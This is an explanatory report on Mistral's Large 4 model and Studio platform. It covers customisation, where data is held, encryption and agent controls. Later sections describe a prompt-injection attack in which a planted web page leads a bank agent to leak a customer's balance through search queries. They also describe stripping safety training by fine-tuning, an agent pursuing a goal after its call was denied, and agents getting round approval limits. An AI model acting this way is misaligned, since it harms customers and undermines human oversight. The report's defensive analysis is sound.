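In *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in* (Ortiz, 2026), Mistral's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, said companies could build their cyber defences on Large 4 without fearing that the model would suddenly disappear. He's right about the copy they have, but it will fall behind as attackers get better tools. Companies also have to keep the surrounding software secure and working with new hardware. The licence for Large 4 gives nobody a right to the weights of Large 5.

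### Training the model on a company's own data

A company that has the weights can also change how the model behaves. Mistral tells customers to customise its models with Forge and then deploy them with Studio. In December 2025, Mistral said its custom training ranged from fine-tuning a model to fully adapting it.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a fairly small set of examples. Suppose a lift manufacturer has 20,000 old fault reports, each with the diagnosis its engineers confirmed. The training program gives the model a report, measures how likely the model was to produce the confirmed diagnosis, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that diagnosis more likely. After many rounds, the model learns the company's part names and typical faults. For a deeper adaptation, the company might first train the model on its manuals and technical drawings, in the same way the model was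 originally trained on general text.

Training suits knowledge that stays the same for years. The manufacturer should let the agent look up facts that change every week, such as stock levels or prices, because each change would otherwise require more training.

Training the model takes much more memory than running it. A common method stores about 16 bytes per parameter: the weight itself, a more precise copy, the latest correction and two running averages of past corrections. For Large 4, that comes to 16.8 terabytes, or the entire memory of eight B300 servers, not counting the memory needed to process the training data.

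Low-rank adaptation uses less memory than retraining all the weights, because it leaves them unchanged and trains small additions to them. For example, a block of weights with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns holds 64 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation trains two thin blocks, one of 8,000 by 16 and one of 16 by 8,000, and adds their product to the original. Together they hold 256,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The servers still have to hold the original model, but they need almost no memory for corrections and averages. The drawback is that small additions can't change the model as deeply.

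The licence lets the manufacturer do all this without Forge, but it could find few outside services to help, because the definition of a model service includes giving outsiders control over the training data. A cloud company that let customers upload examples and fine-tune Large 4 on its servers would probably need Mistral's permission.

In Mistral's release post, Booz Allen, a US consultancy that tested how well Large 4 finds security flaws in code, named customisation as one of the model's attractions. But customers who train their own version take on a recurring cost. When Mistral publishes a better Large 4, the lift manufacturer has to repeat its training on the new weights and test the result, or stay with the old model.

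### Safety becomes the operator's job

Mistral can monitor API use for abuse, block accounts or tighten its filters. Maier reported that Mistral has observed some misuse of Large 4 for cyberattacks in live traffic and is adjusting its safeguards. KIberblick noted that companies running their own copy will get improvements to the model only if they install a new version.

Those companies also have to supply any filters and monitoring around the model, though Mistral trained Large 4 itself to refuse some requests. In *Model weights*, an earlier documentation page, Mistral wrote that its open models were "not tuned for safety" because it wanted users to set their own moderation.

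Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, the highest rate it measured among open models. The preview version refused 95%, Kimi K3 94%, GLM-5.3 87%, Google's Gemma-4-31B 84% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51%. The requests came from three public tests. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT collect harmful requests that a model should refuse, and AgentHarm checks whether an agent with tools will carry out harmful tasks.

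This is a good result for an unmodified model, but the average covers only the cyber requests in those tests, not fraud or weapons. The model also fails to refuse about one request in 29, and an attacker can keep trying. If each new wording had the same 3.4% chance of getting through, 20 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and a skilled attacker would learn from each refusal.

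Many requests are also hard to classify, because a company may want to reproduce a flaw in a program to repair it, and a criminal may want to do the same to exploit it. Mistral wants Large 4 to help the company, but a criminal can pretend to work for one.

The figure's biggest gap is that it applies only while the model's safety training is intact. As Maier pointed out, anyone with the weights can fine-tune that training away, and none of the refusal figures measures this. The method is the same as for the lift manufacturer, except that the training examples show the model answering harmful requests. Mistral gives its own version with reduced moderation only to vetted partners, but it can't stop others from making something similar.

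The model's size offers some protection, because a lone amateur is unlikely to have the hardware to retrain it. But a criminal group could rent the hardware, and only one person has to succeed. The licence terms that KIberblick describes would not forbid retraining the model or sharing the result, and a criminal would be unlikely to obey a licence that did.

Honest customers may also weaken some refusals by accident when they fine-tune the model on fault reports, because fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce the refusals. A company that customises Large 4 therefore can't rely on the 96.6% figure for its own version and has to run the safety tests again.

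Mistral can't withdraw copies of the model that others have downloaded. Other developers have already published their own copies, such as Unsloth's *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF*, which converts the weights for a different program and carries the same licence. These would remain available if Mistral deleted its own files from Hugging Face. If Mistral discovers a dangerous flaw, it can replace the model on its own servers, but each downloaded copy will keep the flaw until the person running it installs something else.

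## Control over data and infrastructure: who runs each part of Studio

A company can run its own copy of Large 4 and still leave customer data with Mistral, because Studio also records what agents and workflows do. Who holds those records depends on who runs two parts of the platform. The **control plane** schedules and tracks work, for example by giving a worker its next task and recording the result. The **data plane** does the work, such as reading an invoice or searching a database.

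Studio's control plane directs work that runs elsewhere. It can do this without seeing the data being processed, but it receives a copy of that data unless the customer changes the settings.

### One payment review in four arrangements

Mistral AI documents three ways to run an agent: in a developer's own process, on the customer's servers with the command `agents serve`, and on Mistral's cloud with `agents deploy`. Mistral also lets enterprise customers run all of Studio in their private cloud or on-premises. A bank could use any of these four options for the agent that reviews suspicious payments.

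On a developer's laptop, the harness, the tools and the session history stay in one Python process, but the model usually runs elsewhere. Mistral's introductory example needs an API key because it sends requests to Mistral for inference. By the end of the review, Mistral has received the alert, the account history, the customer's identity file and the results of the sanctions check.

The bank uses `agents serve` to register the agent with Studio and run the worker on its own server. An alert opens a session in Studio, and the bank's worker collects the task. The tools run inside the bank's network, so Mistral needs no access to the account database. However, Mistral AI's guide to managing sessions refers to "sessions stored by Mistral", which seems to include those of self-hosted agents. If so, Mistral still stores the account history as part of the session.

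With `agents deploy`, Mistral builds the agent from code on GitHub and runs it. The worker is now outside the bank, so the tool that reads account histories needs a way through the bank's firewall and a password for the database. The bank can keep the password in Secrets Manager, Studio's store for credentials, which also runs on Mistral's infrastructure.

If the bank installs all of Studio on its own machines, the sessions, workers and passwords stay there, but requests to the model still go to Mistral if Mistral runs inference. If the bank also runs Large 4 on its own servers, it can keep the whole review inside its network, except for the search for news about the recipient.

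The table assumes default settings and, in the first three columns, a model that Mistral hosts. Mistral describes the full installation only briefly, so most of the last column is inferred.

| | Local | `agents serve` | `agents deploy` | All of Studio at the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Customer and Mistral | Customer and Mistral | Mistral | Customer; also Mistral if it runs inference |
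| Model inference | Mistral | Mistral | Mistral | Customer or Mistral |
| Session history | Customer | Probably Mistral | Mistral | Customer |
| Workflow payloads | Mistral | Mistral | Mistral | Customer |
| Secrets | Customer | Customer, except connector logins | Mistral | Customer |
| Sandbox | Customer | Customer or Mistral | Mistral | Unclear |
| Traces | Customer, unless sent to Studio | Mistral, if switched on | Mistral, if switched on | Customer |

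Payloads are the inputs and outputs of a workflow and its steps. Mistral holds them even in local development, because a worker on a laptop still reports to Mistral's hosted control plane. A developer who tests the invoice workflow with real invoices therefore sends them to Mistral, so invented invoices are safer.

The sandbox is marked unclear in the last column because Mistral AI offers its own sandbox on Mistral Cloud and describes local sandboxes as a tool for development and automated testing. A bank whose agents must run code in production entirely on its own machines should ask Mistral what the installation includes.

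### Where workflow data goes

When Mistral AI launched Workflows in April, it promised that "your data and business logic stay within your perimeter". Mistral hosts Studio, the Workflows API and the Temporal cluster that coordinates runs. Customers run the workers on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many servers, and install them with a ready-made package of settings called a Helm chart.

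The workers poll the platform for tasks, as Mistral AI's *Workers* explains, and Mistral doesn't open connections into the customer's network. The customer can therefore keep its firewall closed to incoming traffic, which removes a common way in for attackers.

But data also travels out through that connection. In the invoice dispute, the text of the invoice goes to the control plane as the workflow's input. A worker fetches it, extracts the supplier and the amount, and sends these back. The control plane records them in the event history, then adds the matching order, the agent's recommendation and the accountant's decision. Mistral's database gradually accumulates most of the file on the dispute.

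By default, it stores all of this as readable text. A table in Mistral AI's *Encryption* lists the inputs and outputs in Mistral's database as "cleartext". The April promise is therefore true of the customer's code, which stays on the customer's workers, but true of the data only after the customer turns on encryption.

### What encryption hides

When encryption is on, the worker encrypts each payload before sending it. It uses AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also detects tampering. The customer generates and keeps the 256-bit key, and Mistral stores only the encrypted data, which it can't read.

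Customers can encrypt every payload or only the fields that a developer marks. Marking fields is easy to get wrong. For example, a developer might mark the supplier's bank account number but not the model's summary of the dispute. If the summary repeats the number, it is stored unencrypted in Mistral's database.

Full encryption makes it harder to investigate mistakes. Studio shows a placeholder instead of each value, so a manager can see that a workflow compared two amounts but not what they were. The company also has to look after the key, because without it, its workers can't read the results they need to resume unfinished workflows. Mistral AI tells customers who replace a key to keep the old one available until all earlier workflows have ended and their histories have expired, which takes about 30 days by default.

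Encryption does little to keep data from Mistral if Mistral also runs the worker, because the worker needs the key. It also doesn't cover the model call, because the activity that reads an invoice has to send the model readable text. If Mistral runs inference, it therefore receives the invoice. Mistral may not keep the invoice for long, though, whereas the event history lasts for weeks.

### Large files and small ones

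Studio limits each workflow input and each activity's input or output to 2 megabytes. Companies can have larger payloads sent automatically to their own storage at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, as described in Mistral AI's *Payload offloading*. The control plane then receives only a reference, such as the file's location. A developer can also mark single fields for offloading, with a default threshold of 1 megabyte.

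Offloading depends on a payload's size, not its sensitivity. Two megabytes of plain text is more than 300,000 English words, so an ordinary contract or medical letter is too small to be offloaded and goes to Mistral's database. If compression shrinks a 3-megabyte payload to one megabyte, that payload also goes to Mistral instead of the company's own storage. A company that wants to keep its data private from Mistral should therefore use encryption whether or not it offloads.

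It isn't entirely clear whether Studio encrypts offloaded payloads when a company uses both offloading and encryption. Mistral AI tells customers that these payloads are encrypted before they leave the worker. But Mistral AI's *Compression* gives the order as compression, offloading and then encryption, which could mean that Studio encrypts only the reference to the payload. A developer can check by opening one of the stored files.

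The company also has to delete these files itself. If it never does, years of invoices pile up in its storage, and if it deletes them too early, a workflow that resumes after a crash won't find its data.

### Traces and metadata

Traces are a separate copy of the data. Each step in a trace can include the model's input and output, the time taken and the number of tokens. Mistral AI offers redaction software that removes passwords and personal data before the trace leaves the customer's systems. Any such filter can miss details that follow no fixed pattern, such as "the widow who owns the bakery opposite the station". Redaction applies only to traces, so the same details may still be in the session or the event history.

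Even with all these protections, Mistral can see when workflows run, how long they take and which steps fail. It also receives the names of workflows and workers. According to Mistral AI's *Self-host workflows*, each worker is named after the machine it runs on by default and reports to the platform about every ten seconds.

Workflow names can reveal sensitive information. If a bank starts a workflow called "merger-due-diligence" 40 times in one night, anyone with access to the control plane could guess what the bank is planning. Studio also lets developers label a run to find it later. The labels probably have to stay readable for the search to work, so they shouldn't include a customer's name or account number.

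### What "wherever you choose" covers

Companies can run agents and workflows on their own machines while Mistral supplies the control plane, so Mistral's November promise of deployment "wherever you choose" holds for those parts of Studio. Only enterprise customers can move the control plane as well.

Mistral's documentation conflicts on where apps run. Mistral states twice on the Studio overview page that they run on Mistral Cloud. But according to its documentation index, the introduction to self-hosting covers running "agents, workflows, and apps on your own infrastructure, with Mistral orchestration".

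The overview is probably right, because Mistral's instructions for deploying an app all use its managed service, while the self-hosting guides cover agents and workflows. An enterprise customer might negotiate something else, but other companies can expect their apps to run on Mistral's cloud. In the invoice dispute, this would put the contract, the gate records and the accountant's decision on Mistral's servers whenever the app displays them, even if the manufacturer runs every worker itself. The manufacturer could avoid this by building its own web page that sends the decision to the workflow.

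Traces come only with the Enterprise tier, so a smaller company that runs its own workers would also need other software to see what its agents do.

### ABANCA and BNP Paribas

The Spanish bank ABANCA hosts Studio in its own cloud but leaves inference to Mistral. The bank's head of data engineering and AI said this lets it keep control of its infrastructure and how sensitive customer data is accessed and used.

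ABANCA's stored sessions, event histories and passwords should all be in its own environment, and it doesn't need a terabyte of GPU memory to use Large 4. But Mistral would still receive the details of any payment an agent reviewed. The bank could share less by replacing each customer's name and account number with a code before the model call and restoring them afterwards, though Mistral would still receive the amounts and dates.

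BNP Paribas said it runs Studio on its own infrastructure because its AI systems handle some of its most sensitive processes. It didn't say where the model runs. If the bank also runs the model, which would fit its stated reason, Mistral receives no data from an ordinary payment review.

Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (August 2026) reported that most of the company's customers run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments. This doesn't show how many of them also run Studio there.

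On-premises agents may also have fewer features or be less tested. For its older durable agents, Mistral labelled the session type that companies could use on their own machines "Experimental / On-premises". A bank should check whether the new agents work equally well without Mistral's cloud.

Even with a full installation, the security team has to consider risks from Mistral, because the bank still runs Mistral's software. Mistral AI has published a security advisory about a supply-chain attack that affected its SDK packages. In such an attack, someone tampers with software before customers install it. The bank can limit the damage by checking each update before installing it and blocking unexpected connections out of its network.

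### Retention and location on Mistral's servers

Companies that use Mistral's inference can choose where their data is processed and limit how long Mistral keeps it. By default, Mistral keeps API requests and answers for 30 days to check for abuse, according to ConductAtlas' *Data Retention*, a record of Mistral's privacy policy. It keeps data in the old Agents API until the customer closes the account.

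With zero data retention, Mistral keeps requests and answers only for as long as it takes to generate the output, instead of storing them for 30 days. Customers have to request it and give a reason, and Mistral AI's *Zero data retention* says that Mistral may refuse.

Zero retention covers single requests to a model, such as summarising a contract or reading a scanned page. It excludes agents, conversations, document libraries, uploaded files and traces, all of which Studio has to store to work. It also excludes models in public preview, so a company that tested Large 4 before its release on 29 October couldn't have used zero retention for those tests.

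A workflow needs both zero retention and encryption if the customer doesn't want Mistral to keep the model's output. Suppose a hospital's workflow has an activity that asks Large 4 to summarise a medical letter. Under zero retention, Mistral deletes the request and the summary from its inference service, but the activity then returns the summary to the control plane, which stores it for 30 days by default.

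Location is a separate setting. Mistral runs endpoints (web addresses that accept requests) for the EU and the US and charges 10% more for them, which would raise the cost of the payment review on Large 4 from about 5 cents to about 5.5 cents. Mistral AI's *Regional inference* explains that the ordinary endpoint comes with no commitment about location. Mistral AI has also advertised its hosted API as "hosted in the EU", but a company legally required to keep data in Europe should rely on the more cautious statement and pay the surcharge for the EU endpoint.

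The EU endpoint also uses data centres in EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland), and Mistral AI allows limited transfers to subcontractors outside the chosen region. Agents, batch jobs and file storage aren't available on regional endpoints. The choice of region doesn't apply to the control plane, so a bank that pays for European inference can't rely on that setting to control where Mistral stores its workflow histories.

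### A day without Mistral's cloud

If Mistral's cloud is unreachable for a day, an agent running on a developer's laptop stops at its next model call, but the session up to that point remains on the laptop. The company's apps and anything it deployed with `agents deploy` stop completely.

With `agents serve`, or with workflows on the company's own workers, the machines keep running during the outage but get no new tasks from Mistral. A worker that was paying a supplier when the outage began can finish the payment but can't report it, which creates the same risk of a double payment as a crash. Agents' approval requests will probably have expired.

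ABANCA would be better off because its control plane runs in its own environment. A workflow could still look up orders, compare amounts and wait for signatures. It would fail only at steps that need the model, and the bank could prepare by arranging a second inference supplier. Mistral AI's *Deployment* lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google, IBM, Snowflake and Outscale as hosts for its models, though they may not all offer the same models. The bank would have to test any replacement model in advance.

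The outage would barely affect a bank that also runs the model, unless its employees approve payments in an app on Mistral's cloud. But the bank would have to handle its own outages, and if it had only one server for Large 4, it could easily lose more working days to a broken GPU than to outages at Mistral.

Mistral also sells a Priority Tier, which was in public preview in August, with a guaranteed level of availability. Guarantees like this usually give the customer money back after an outage. They also allow some downtime. For example, 99.9% availability, a common figure in cloud contracts, permits almost nine hours a year.

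### A court orders Mistral to hand over data

If a French court ordered Mistral to hand over everything it holds on one customer, what the company could produce would depend on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | What Mistral could hand over |
|---|---|
| Agent on a laptop | Up to 30 days of model requests and answers |
| Agent run with `agents serve` | The same, plus stored sessions and any traces |
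| Agent run with `agents deploy` | All of the above, plus the agent's code, passwords and any files in its sandbox |
| Workflows on the customer's workers | Event histories, readable by default; with full encryption, unreadable payloads and readable metadata |
| All of Studio at the customer, inference by Mistral | Up to 30 days of model requests and answers |
| Studio and the model at the customer | Account and billing records |

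Zero retention would end the 30-day storage of requests in both the laptop setup and ABANCA's arrangement, but it would not help with stored sessions. Mistral documents its encryption for workflows, so a company that uses `agents serve` should ask whether that encryption also covers stored sessions.

A court might also order Mistral to start keeping one customer's requests. Encryption wouldn't prevent this, because the model needs readable text. Passwords are a particular risk with `agents deploy`, since they may give access to other systems whose data Mistral never stored.

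If BNP Paribas self-hosts, a court could still order the bank to hand over the data. But the bank would know about the order and could contest it or ask the court to narrow it. If the order goes to Mistral, the customer may find out only afterwards, particularly if the court demands secrecy.

### Hosting on Outscale

Companies that don't want to run Studio themselves or have Mistral run it can use Outscale, a French cloud provider owned by the software company Dassault Systèmes. In *AI Studio and Le Chat Enterprise*, Outscale promises that all processed data stays on its infrastructure, which holds the SecNumCloud 3.2 qualification. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards this qualification to cloud services that meet its security rules, which include limits on non-European ownership. Outscale also has the certification that France requires for hosting health data, so a French hospital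 could consider it.

Outscale still uses the 2025 names for Mistral's products and mentions agents but not workflows or apps, so a hospital should ask which version of Studio it would get. The hospital would also be trusting Outscale instead of Mistral, and a French court could send its order to Outscale.

### Sovereign AI and American law

Mistral sells all of this as "sovereign AI". *Cloudera and Mistral Partner for Sovereign Enterprise AI*, Mistral AI's announcement of its partnership with the data company Cloudera, defined it as AI that keeps "data, intelligence, compute, and operations under the customer's control". The partners also offered to run Mistral's models in air-gapped environments (networks with no outside connection). That offer was for models and doesn't mean that every part of Studio can run there.

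By this definition, the supplier's nationality has little effect on control. A German manufacturer that runs the Chinese model Kimi K3 on its own servers has more control over its data than one that uses Mistral's cloud. Nationality matters when someone else holds the data, because it affects which governments can demand the data.

Many European companies worry about the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law. It lets American authorities, usually with a warrant, require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in Frankfurt. Mistral has an advantage over Microsoft and Google here because it has no American parent company that a US court could order to retrieve the data.

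This protection has gaps. Mistral does business in the United States and offers inference in data centres there, and US courts can have jurisdiction over foreign companies with enough activity in the country. It is uncertain how far that jurisdiction would extend to data in Europe, and a US order to hand over such data might conflict with a French company's duties under European privacy law.

Mistral's suppliers may be the easier target. An undated profile on the directory Europe Alternatives lists Google Cloud in Ireland as Mistral's main inference provider. Mistral has been building its own data centres, so the profile may be out of date. Customers can check the current list of subcontractors and have ten days to object to a new subcontractor.

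Some of Studio's own features also involve American companies. Microsoft owns GitHub, which supplies the code for `agents deploy`. The three storage services Mistral names for large payloads are American too. ABANCA didn't say who operates its "own cloud environment". If the operator is American, US authorities could serve it with a warrant.

Encrypting stored data with a key that only the customer holds protects it better than choosing a European supplier, because the supplier then can't decrypt the data for a court in any country. This encryption can't protect a request while the model is processing it. A company unwilling to accept that risk has to run the model itself, on machines it controls.

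Even then, it would almost certainly use American chips. Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's chief technology officer, acknowledged in June that Europe has no equivalent. He told Fortune (2026) that, for now, sovereignty is "really about getting control where we can". This dependence mainly threatens supply, since Nvidia doesn't normally receive the data its chips process. A US export ban could stop BNP Paribas from buying more servers, but the ones it already has would keep running.

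## Control over actions: permissions, approvals and guardrails

A bank that runs Studio and Large 4 entirely on its own servers still has to decide what its agents may do. Software outside the model carries out the model's tool calls, so the bank can place limits between a call and its execution, and Studio offers four kinds of limits.

| Limit | What it does to a tool call | Example for an agent that answers bank customers |
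|---|---|---|
| Permission | Makes the call impossible if the agent has no access | The agent's login can read accounts but not change them |
| Guardrail | Always blocks a forbidden call | The agent can never send money to a sanctioned country |
| Approval | Holds the call until someone agrees | A refund above €500 waits for an employee |
| Hook | Runs a developer's code, which can change or stop the call | The code removes account numbers from outgoing emails |

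All four work whatever the model writes, unlike the refusals that Mistral trained into Large 4.

### What an agent can reach

Permissions are the most dependable limit on an agent, because it can't misuse a system it can't reach. Most agents reach other systems through connectors, and Mistral AI lets administrators manage access to a connector's tools. A bank could let an agent use the tool that reads customer emails but not the one that sends emails.

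According to Mistral, once an administrator shares a connector with a workspace, every agent, workflow and app there can call it. This saves developers work, but it also means that a connector set up for one careful project is available to the next, which might process messages from strangers. In Mistral's November announcement, the consultancy Capgemini said Studio "aims to let us decide exactly which systems the agents can access". The cautious wording is appropriate because Studio supplies the settings, but the customer has to configure them correctly for each connector.

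An agent's permissions also depend on whose access it uses. An administrator can create a service account, a non-human identity with its own roles and credentials. If a bank's agent uses a service account that can open salary files, an employee who isn't allowed to see those files could ask the agent what a colleague earns. A workflow that acts on the employee's behalf would avoid this, because it would have only that employee's access.

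Mistral allows such workflows only in a "hardened" deployment, which restricts workflow registration to authorised users and service accounts. Without this limit, an employee could probably register a workflow and use it to act with the access of anyone who ran it.

Agents also need passwords for other systems. The SDK lets a tool use a password that doesn't appear in its code, so copying the code to GitHub doesn't expose it. Developers choose which outside addresses an agent's commands can contact from a sandbox. Studio can add a password to a permitted connection without putting it in the sandbox. A malicious program in the sandbox could misuse the connection while running, but couldn't steal the password and use it later.

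One of Mistral's sample agents applies the same principle to code review. It reads proposed changes to a GitHub project and runs their tests without giving the tests access to secrets. This is a sensible precaution because the tests are programs that a stranger may have written.

### From request to result

The limits apply to a single tool call in roughly this order:

1. The model requests a call, choosing from the tools the developer gave the agent.
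2. The guardrails check the call. According to Mistral AI's documentation, this happens before any hook or tool runs, so a forbidden call stops here.
3. Hooks run, and if the call needs approval, the turn pauses.
4. The tool runs with whatever access its login and network rules allow, and the result goes back to the model.

This order could let an unchecked action through. If a guardrail allows a €400 payment and a hook then changes the amount to €4,000, the bank makes a payment that the guardrail never checked. A hook that changes a call after an analyst has approved it would cause the same problem. The SDK provides a scripted model for testing cases like these. Developers write the tool calls themselves, including forbidden ones, and see which get through.

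Hooks can also enforce limits across several calls. In one of Mistral's examples, a hook counts an agent's calls within a turn and stops the agent from using the same tool repeatedly.

Mistral also uses the word "guardrail" for a different product. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes rules that a developer can attach to an API request. A moderation model scores the incoming text in several categories, and if a score exceeds the developer's threshold, the API rejects the request before Large 4 receives it. Developers can choose whether to block requests when the moderation service fails.

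These rules check only what goes into the model. A polite request to refund a customer could pass every category and still lead the model to pay the wrong person. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, similarly says that in its own agent tools, filters around the model don't check what the agent is about to send to a tool. It recommends a separate check before each tool call, and another on the result when a tool brings in outside material such as web pages.

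### An analyst and a suspicious payment

In Mistral's payment example, the agent reads its five sources without approval and needs an analyst's approval only to open a case file. If the bank required approval for every call, each alert would need six decisions instead of one.

While a call waits for approval, the session contains the proposed call and everything the agent has read. Mistral AI stores the session for agents started with `agents serve` or `agents deploy`, so the request survives a crash. But if a bank leaves a request pending over a weekend, the customer's identity file also stays in the session all weekend.

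Either a program or a person can answer an approval request. A bank could let its own software approve routine cases and send the rest to an analyst. Mistral also publishes an example in which a desktop program and a web page show the same session and both try to answer the same request. Two analysts could likewise open the same case and both answer it, so the bank's software has to handle the second answer.

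The bank also has to verify that the person answering is an analyst. *Azure Human Approvals* (Bertram, 2026), a guide to Microsoft's agent platform, describes three companies that say they require human approval. One posts a message in a chat channel, but no process waits for the reply. Another has a yes-or-no field that the calling program fills in itself. Only the third stops the run until an identified person decides.

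Studio can pause the run, and a Studio app can provide the login. A bank that collects answers some other way has to check identities itself and protect the credentials its software uses to answer. In another of Mistral's examples, a separate program answers a waiting turn using the turn's ID. An agent that could run commands on a machine holding the right key might be able to approve its own request.

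### After the analyst refuses

Mistral describes the handling of denied tool calls most clearly for the older Conversations API. If the analyst denies a call there, the tool doesn't run and the model answers without its result. The new SDK probably works in much the same way, since an agent has to do something after a call is denied.

Developers can make an agent pause for confirmation regardless of the model's output. Mistral's *Human-in-the-Loop Tool Confirmation* demonstrates this with a travel agent program. The user asks it to check the weather in five French towns and book a flight to the warmest without asking for confirmation. The program still stops if the developer has marked the booking function as requiring confirmation. If the booking is refused, the developer's code can pass on a reason, such as "Denied by user".

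A refusal blocks one call, but the agent may still pursue the same goal. If an analyst refuses to open a case because the recipient is the customer's landlord, the agent should record that and finish. It might instead rephrase the case and ask again, or email its suspicions to a colleague. The bank can prevent the email by not giving the agent an email tool, and can use a hook to stop repeated requests.

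The approval also doesn't catch alerts that the agent wrongly dismisses. If the agent classifies the €9,800 transfer as harmless, it doesn't open a case, so the analyst receives no approval request. For a bank looking for money laundering, this is probably the more serious error. The bank would need another rule, such as having an analyst review every dismissed alert above a certain amount and a random sample of the others.

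OpenAI's *AML Analysis with the Agents SDK on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) handles a similar fictional alert more cautiously. The agent's tools are all read-only, and it proposes an assessment. Ordinary code checks the agent's important claims against separate calculations and controls what happens next. A qualified person decides whether the agent may start drafting. The example does not file a report with the authorities.

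The same check would work well in Mistral's version. A few lines of code could compare the payment with the account history and catch a review that called it "twice" or "80 times" the customer's previous largest payment when the correct figure is 8.5 times. Code can't decide as easily whether a newspaper article is about the recipient or someone with the same name, so the analyst could concentrate on that.

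### Approvals from a team of agents

When an agent starts subagents, one approval policy can cover all of them. In Mistral's example, a lead agent starts one subagent to test software and another to write its documentation, and a single policy on the lead agent's session applies to both. If the lead agent's turn is blocked, the result lists the open requests from any agent in the group.

Sharing one policy is much easier than watching each subagent separately, and a developer can't forget to add it to a new one. But a shared policy has to suit every subagent. A rule that lets the tester run any command would be too permissive for a documentation writer that also reads web pages.

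Large groups of agents can produce more approval requests than one developer can answer in time. If each agent in Mistral's 300-agent sample program asked for approval once, all at about the same time, a developer who spent 30 seconds on each request would need two and a half hours. With the default limit of one hour, 180 of the 300 requests would expire before the developer could answer them.

Limits on single actions also become weaker. If payments under €5,000 need no approval, ten subagents could each pay the same supplier €4,900, for a total of €49,000. This could happen without any planning if each agent found the same unpaid invoice. The bank would have to count payments across the group, or set the limit in the payment system, which handles every transfer.

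### Prompt injection

Mistakes like these can happen without an attacker. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, and the model follows them. *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do* (Stevens, 2026) describes how such instructions can reach an agent through support tickets, documents and database query results.

The attack works because a model receives its instructions and its data as one sequence of tokens. An employee who finds "forward all invoices to this address" in a customer's letter knows that the customer can't give that order. A model usually recognises this too, but nothing in its design guarantees it. Stevens therefore recommends planning for cases where the attack succeeds.

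In Mistral's example of such planning, a bank's support agent can read customer accounts and search the web. Both abilities are useful when a customer asks about a charge from a company the agent has to look up. Together, they also give an attacker a way to get data out of the bank.

For example, the attacker could create a web page about an unfamiliar charge and include instructions for AI systems to look up the customer's balance and then search for it along with a certain phrase. The agent finds the page, reads the account and makes the search, which sends the balance outside the bank in the query. If the agent can also open pages, the attacker could get it to open a web address on the attacker's server that has the balance written into the address.

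Simon Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta". Mistral's example avoids it by switching off web search once the agent has read private data. So the agent can look up the unfamiliar company before it looks up the account, but it can't search the web again afterwards.

The rule reliably stops data from leaving through web search, because code enforces it. Even if the attacker's page fully deceives the model, the model cannot make the search. The customer loses some service, because if the account shows a second unfamiliar charge, the agent has to start a new session or pass the question to an employee.

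Other attacks remain possible:

- **Other ways out.** An email tool, a connector to a shared document or a sandbox with internet access could carry the balance just as well. The agent's reply is also a way out if the person chatting with it is the attacker and asks about someone else's account.
- **Harmful actions inside the bank.** An instruction to change a customer's address or cancel a card doesn't need the web at all.
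- **Poisoned text that is already in the session.** If the agent searches first, the attacker's instructions are still there when it opens the account.
- **Private data from another source.** The rule might not notice if a customer pastes account details into the chat, or if a subagent reads the account and reports to an agent that can still search.

A bank can close most of these gaps with permissions. It can let the agent read only the account of the logged-in customer, which also prevents an attacker from using the agent to look up other customers. For email, *AI Tool Guardrails*, documentation from another vendor, Archestra, suggests a rule that checks the recipients. Messages within the company are sent automatically, while messages to anyone outside it need approval or are blocked.

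Administrators can also set organisation-wide limits on which websites Mistral's search can reach. A list of permitted sites would make the attacker's page much harder for the search to find, though a permitted site with customer reviews or comments could still contain hidden instructions.

### Does approval keep people in control?

Mistral's promise of control over agents relies heavily on approvals. Requiring a person to agree to every risky action keeps people in control only if the company knows in advance which actions are risky, the reviewer can see what is about to happen and pays attention, and the agent has no other way to achieve the same result.

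Companies often can't identify risky actions by the tool's name, because the same tool might delete one duplicate record or 10,000 customer records. In the developer essay *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, Holloran (2026) advises deciding whether to require approval by how much damage a call could do. That requires a rule that checks the call's details, such as the number of records or the recipient of an email.

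Even specialists misjudge which commands need approval. GCVE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) records a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The approval system worked as designed, but the list of commands exempt from it was too broad and included some that an attacker could use to read files and send their contents over the network.

Deciding what to show reviewers is easier. Holloran recommends showing the actual contents of the call instead of the model's explanation. A model manipulated by a prompt injection might describe a transfer as "refund for a late card delivery" when the account number in the call belongs to the attacker. An accountant who sees only the explanation will probably approve the transfer, but has a good chance of catching the fraud if that account number appears next to the customer's usual one.

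The argument is weakest on whether users pay attention to what they approve. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 93% of its permission requests. This figure comes from real use, but it doesn't show whether the approvals were right. If 7% of requests were harmful, users could produce the same approval rate by refusing exactly those requests or by refusing 7% of all requests at random, which would let 93% of the harmful ones through.

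Other figures suggest that people do get tired of being asked. In February 2026, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so many of them may have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. An analyst who receives one request and then does other work can't watch the agent this way.

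These users are programmers who can usually undo a bad edit, so the figures may not apply to bank staff, who have legal duties and supervisors. A bank can measure its own reviewers by adding invented cases that they should refuse. If they approve 20 out of 50, they catch only 60% of such mistakes, and the bank can see which ones they miss.

Asking for approval less often probably helps too. Anthropic reported in 2025 that running Claude Code in a sandbox reduced permission requests by 84% in its internal use, because the agent could work freely within fixed limits. The company deploying the agent then has to trust the sandbox, but it can test a sandbox more easily than an employee's concentration.

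In Mistral's older API, several calls can wait for approval at once, and a program can send all the decisions together. This makes it easy to build an "approve all" button, and a reviewer with 30 open requests will be tempted to use it instead of checking each one.

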